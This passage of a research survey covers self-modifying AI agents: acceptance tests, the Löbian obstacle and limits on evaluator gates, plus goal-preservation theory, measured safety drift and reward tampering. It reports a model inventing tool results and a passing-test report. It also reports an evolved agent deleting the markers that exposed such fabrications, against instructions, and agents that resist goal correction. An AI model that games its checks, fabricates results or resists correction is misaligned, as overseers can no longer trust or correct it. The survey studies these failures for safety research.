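α(k) = δ / (k(k + 1)).

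With δ = 0.05, the first attempt is allowed a 0.025 probability of false acceptance, the second 0.0083 and the third 0.0042, and the total never exceeds 0.05, even over infinitely many attempts. The probability of at least one false acceptance can't exceed this total, so if the scoring rule stays the same, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement. This holds even if the editor learns from earlier results, provided that each test is valid for the version it examines.

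Without such a rule, mistakes are common. In one simulation, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical integration routine and kept any change that did better on eight sampled problems. Over 40 rounds, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that brought no improvement.

The difficulty is the amount of evidence required. One of the tests that Wu and colleagues use looks only at tasks where the two versions get different results. If the new version solves W tasks that the current one fails, and fails L tasks that the current one solves, then

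p = the probability of at least W heads in W + L tosses of a fair coin.

A typical edit in the DGM gained about 7 of 58 tasks and lost about 6, which gives p = 0.5. An unusually good edit that gained 9 and lost 5 would have p = 0.21. Both are far above the first threshold of 0.025. At the same rates of gain and loss, the good edit would need over 200 tasks to pass on the first attempt and close to 1,000 on the eightieth. The DGM made 80 attempts and tested most agents on 60 tasks or fewer, so it would have accepted almost no edits under this rule.

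The rule would also have rejected the two ancestors of the DGM's best agent that scored lower than their parents. But Wu and colleagues let any search method supply the candidates, so the DGM could explore freely and require a certificate only for the version that someone wants to install. A rise from 20% to 50% on 200 new tasks would pass easily.

A certificate also covers less than Schmidhuber's proof, which covers everything the machine will do later, including further rewrites. The certificate covers only the average score of one frozen version on a stated kind of task. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine experiments, an agent's score was only loosely related to its descendants' scores, so a certified agent could still be a worse starting point for more changes.

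The guarantee also requires that the editor can't touch the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget, which Wu and colleagues call the protected verification layer. A Gödel machine can rewrite the corresponding part of itself, like everything else in it.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that relies on proofs has a particular problem with trusting its successors. Suppose agent A takes an action only if its logic, T, proves that the action is safe. A wants to hand over to B, a faster program that will face situations A can't foresee. B follows the same rule and uses the same logic. A can easily prove that

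if B takes an action, then T proves that the action is safe.

To approve B, it also needs to know that

if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then T already proves φ. A can therefore take the second step only for actions that it can already prove safe without B's help. It has no general way to trust the proofs that B will find later, even though A relies on T for its own decisions.

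This is the Löbian obstacle. Moser and colleagues cite work on it by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in 2013 and by Soares and Fallenstein in 2015. One way around it is to give B a weaker logic that T can prove sound, but then each generation has a weaker logic than the one before. A Gödel machine could face the same obstacle if it tried to justify a new proof searcher that used the machine's own axioms.

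Current agents avoid the obstacle because they don't try to prove anything about their successors. The DGM judges a child by its test results, which requires a good evaluator but no assumptions about how the child reasons.

### What an automatic evaluator can guarantee

Moser and colleagues ask what the best possible evaluator could guarantee. Their "gate" is a program that decides whether a new program should replace the current one. Ideally, it would accept every improvement and nothing else. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can do this for every possible program.

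The proof is short. Let a program's score be 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and let p be a program that scores 0. Now write q so that it runs the gate on the pair (p, q) and does the opposite of what the gate expects:

- If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0, and the gate has accepted a program that is no better than p.
- If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1, and the gate has turned down an improvement.

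Kleene's recursion theorem shows that programs like q, which refer to their own code, exist. Gates that make random choices have the same problem, as do gates that only have to find one improvement among many proposals. Keeping the gate secret makes q harder to write, but the guarantee is still false.

This result is a worst case, closely related to Rice's theorem about programs, and does not apply directly in practice, where evaluators stop each test after a fixed time. The time limit prevents the trick because q would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than q's limit allows. Moser and colleagues prove that a gate can be reliable with respect to the time-limited score.

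A second result is more worrying for real systems because it doesn't require self-reference or any attempt to fool the gate. Suppose an agent can solve all ten tasks in a benchmark, but too slowly to finish within the time limit. Each edit makes it fast at one task but unable to do another.

| Edits accepted | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks the agent can solve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
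| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

The measured score rises with every edit, so the gate accepts all of them, and the agent loses half its abilities. The Self-Improving Coding Agent had a five-minute limit and a score that rewarded speed, so it could in principle have given up abilities for a higher score in the same way. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

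### When an agent would preserve its goals

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system will protect its goals from change, because a future self with other goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a formal version of this claim in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), and showed that it holds only for agents that anticipate the effects of modifying themselves and judge the future by their current goals.

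In their model, every action has two parts. The agent does something in the world and picks the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. The table shows three ways it might evaluate its options.

| Agent | Which utility function judges the future? | Whose actions does the agent predict? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | the one it will have by then | those of its present policy, or of the changed one | switches to a utility function that is always satisfied |
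| Ignorant | its present one | those of its present policy | has no preference and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | its present one | those of the policy it will have by then | makes only harmless changes |

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program that discovers a bug. By typing a certain command instead of a move, it can set its own utility to 1 forever. If γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later step, the hedonistic agent values this future at

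1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

the highest value possible, so it types the command. The ignorant agent sees no effect on its later play, because it predicts that it will keep playing as before. The realistic agent predicts that its future self will no longer care about winning and will lose games. Its present utility function counts those losses, so it leaves the bug alone.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already reached a similar conclusion, but Everitt and colleagues note that its proof shows only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, as long as the agent follows it.

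The theorem assumes that the agent foresees how a change will affect its behaviour, judges the result by its current utility function, and always chooses the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens when agents are imperfect. If the agent has an inaccurate model of the world, slightly wrong values or the wrong discount factor, the resulting misalignment doesn't grow over time. But if it sometimes fails to choose the best action, as language-model agents do, the misalignment can grow exponentially. One of those bad actions may be a rewrite that makes further bad actions more likely.

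Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that goal preservation also has a drawback, because a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to fix a mistake in its utility function. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that a self-modifying agent should above all remain correctable. They describe a learner that receives both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually edits its own learning rule to give the corrections less weight. Its task performance could keep improving, so a test of its current behaviour might not detect the change.

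### Is there a utility function in present agents?

The evaluator comes closest because it applies the same standard to every version of the agent, and the agent usually can't edit it. But it measures only what its tests cover, so if an edit makes a coding agent careless with private data, its SWE-bench score stays the same.

The system prompt and files such as AGENTS.md can describe more of what people want. In many designs, though, the agent can edit some of this text, and no part of the scaffold checks how a proposed edit would affect the goals written there. Changes to the scaffold can't remove tendencies that training has put in the frozen weights, such as refusing harmful requests. But whether the agent acts on those tendencies depends on the prompt, which the scaffold writes.

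An agent is most like the ignorant agent in the table when it saves a note because the note helped today, without considering how it will affect decisions next month. If so, we would expect such agents to change by accident, without trying to defend or attack their own goals.

### Measured drift after self-modification

Several experiments have found changes of this sort. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts. It ran on a frozen model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and spent three rounds collecting strategies from the ordinary programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Before this, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories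 as references instead of rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

The change can also be sudden. In a customer-service simulation, an agent's behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds. Then the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. By round 60, its safety had fallen sharply.

Drift doesn't require memory either. Shao and colleagues had an optimizer rearrange the steps of a coding agent to raise its score on programming exercises. The final version wrote three answers and picked one, and the agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request can be the most dangerous.

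A longer prompt might make a model less careful regardless of what the prompt contains. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that collected notes only from harmless web tasks and then received harmful requests from a benchmark called BrowserART. In the control condition, extra system instructions of the same length replaced the notes. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

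| Model | Without notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

So the content of the notes matters, not their length. The notes came from tasks the agents were right to carry out, and they describe how to complete tasks but never when to refuse them. Adding notes about refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

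Some of the increase reflects greater ability to complete tasks rather than greater willingness to do harm. Zhao and colleagues read through cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found some where the notes had only taught the agent the right output format, which let it finish a harmful task it would previously have failed. These made up at most 17% of the cases for any model on BrowserART, but up to 39% on a benchmark of household tasks.

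*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with otherwise identical assistants that couldn't. Over 3,435 attempts each, the self-modifying assistants had 1,105 safety failures (32%) and the others had 833 (24%). The difference in everyday use is probably smaller, because the researchers used a search that rewrote the tasks to find cases where only the self-modifying assistant failed.

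In the cases that this search selected, the assistant failed most often when it could rewrite its tools, at 56%, compared with 39% for instructions and 37% for memory. One assistant wrote a tool that removed private details only on request, when removing them by default would have been safer. A monitor that read the model's reasoning prevented about 90% of the harmful outputs caused by changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those caused by changes to tools. The reasoning can look normal when the fault is in the tool's code.

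These results fit the picture of an agent that changes by accident. They also show the direction of the change, which the theory leaves open. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent has no preference among self-modifications, so it could change in any direction. Real agents mostly save what worked, which pushes them toward acting and away from caution. But refusal rates and privacy failures measure behaviour, and don't establish that an agent had a goal before the change and a different one afterwards.

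### A version that disabled the check

Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not rule out a danger that researchers now call reward tampering. A realistic chess agent won't change its utility function, but it might still hack the chess program to report wins. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau modelled agents that can alter their own observations in this way, and argued that an agent that maximises reward would do so.

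In a real example from the DGM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without running any tool, when a conversation became very long. In one case, it invented a full report of passing tests. Jenny Zhang and colleagues used the DGM to look for a version of the agent that didn't do this. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool ran. If the markers appeared in the model's text, the checking program flagged an imitated tool call.

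One version reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits. It had removed the markers that the checking program needed to detect invented tool results, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent results. The best version that kept the markers scored 1.67, partly by deleting invented results from the model's output.

The edit looks like routine tidying, and a comment in the code describes it that way. It replaces the markers with a neater record of each tool call. As with the limits that disappeared from the Self-Taught Optimizer's programs, the agent may not have intended to cheat.

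In the theory's terms, the scoring rule stayed the same and the agent changed the data that the rule depends on. A perfectly realistic agent could do this too, so goal preservation offers no protection. The developers found that such tricks were more common when agents could see the checking program, but hiding it wasn't enough, because the code that wrote the markers was also part of the measurement and was in the agent's own repository. Wu and colleagues' certificates would also have failed here unless the protected layer had included that code. Protecting it is hard if the evaluator needs information about what happens inside the agent.

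Some newer systems deliberately change how they measure performance. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The changes take place in separate periods to keep the signal stable. A higher score in a later period need not mean a better agent, because the standard may have changed.

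### A limit on learning

An agent can also lose the ability to learn from its data, even if its goals and its evaluator are sound. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) illustrates this with a program that learns to separate two classes of points on a line using a polynomial. The program raises the polynomial's degree by one whenever a higher degree improves the program's utility. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labelling of d + 1 different points, so degree 59 is enough to fit 60 examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit at that degree is therefore no evidence that the program will classify new points correctly, even if every step towards it improved the program's utility.

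Their theorem generalizes this. The agent keeps its guarantee of learning from enough data, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach through its self-modification rule has a capacity below a fixed bound. Capacity here means the largest number of examples that the set can fit with every possible labelling. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which isn't true for an agent that plays a single long game or chooses its own tasks.

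As a safeguard, the three researchers propose a rule with two gates. A change must improve the score on separate validation data by a set margin, and it must keep capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. Most of the systems described so far have some version of the first gate. Few have the second, although RRSI's limits on edit size and extra tokens serve a similar purpose.

Limiting a scaffold's length, as Hermes Agent does with its memory files, is a simple cap that gives the fixed bound the theorem requires. But the guarantee is as weak in practice as the Self-Taught Optimizer's, because a search with 60 or even 200 tasks has far too little data.

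The theorem doesn't imply that agents with growing code will fail, either. It concerns the worst possible distribution of tasks, and a language model tends to write plausible programs rather than arbitrary ones. The theorem is useful in practice as a warning that a series of measured gains can come from added capacity alone. The evolved program for ALFWorld, which contains long lists of where objects are usually found, illustrates how this can happen.

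### Whether a fixed outer loop rules out embeddedness

In most of these experiments, the agent works inside an outer loop that it can't edit. The DGM as a whole is an ordinary search program that generates other programs and scores them. Code goes in and a score comes out, so the Cartesian separation remains, but at the outer loop rather than at the agent. The outer loop also instructs the agents to modify themselves, so they don't make that decision. A critic could reasonably conclude that such systems reveal little about embedded agents, which have no fixed evaluator outside the world they act in.

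The critic is largely right about two of the theories. The Löbian obstacle and the goal-preservation theorem concern agents that reason about their successors and decide whether to create them. In the DGM, the outer loop makes that decision by counting solved tasks. The DGM therefore can't show what an agent that understood the consequences would choose, however many versions it tries.

The objection is weaker for altered measurements. The developers of the DGM intended to keep the agent separate from its evaluator, but an edit to the agent's code changed what the evaluator could detect. The two were parts of the same system, and the developers had overlooked a connection between them. Demski and Garrabrant list this lack of well-defined input and output channels as a feature of embedded agents.

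It also doesn't apply to agents that change while they run. Continual Harness applies each edit at the next step, with no outer loop to compare versions and discard the bad ones. Gödel Agent can disable the code that does its rewriting.

But even these agents are far from the ones in the theory. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that complete self-improvement requires a program that can read and simulate an adequate description of itself, and they find no evidence that current language models can do this. An agent can read its whole scaffold, but it can't work out from the weights what its model will do with a new prompt. The Gödel machine, by contrast, starts with axioms about all of its own code, and the realistic agent knows what every change will lead to. Emmy has a similar limit to current agents, because she is too small to hold a complete model of the world that contains her.
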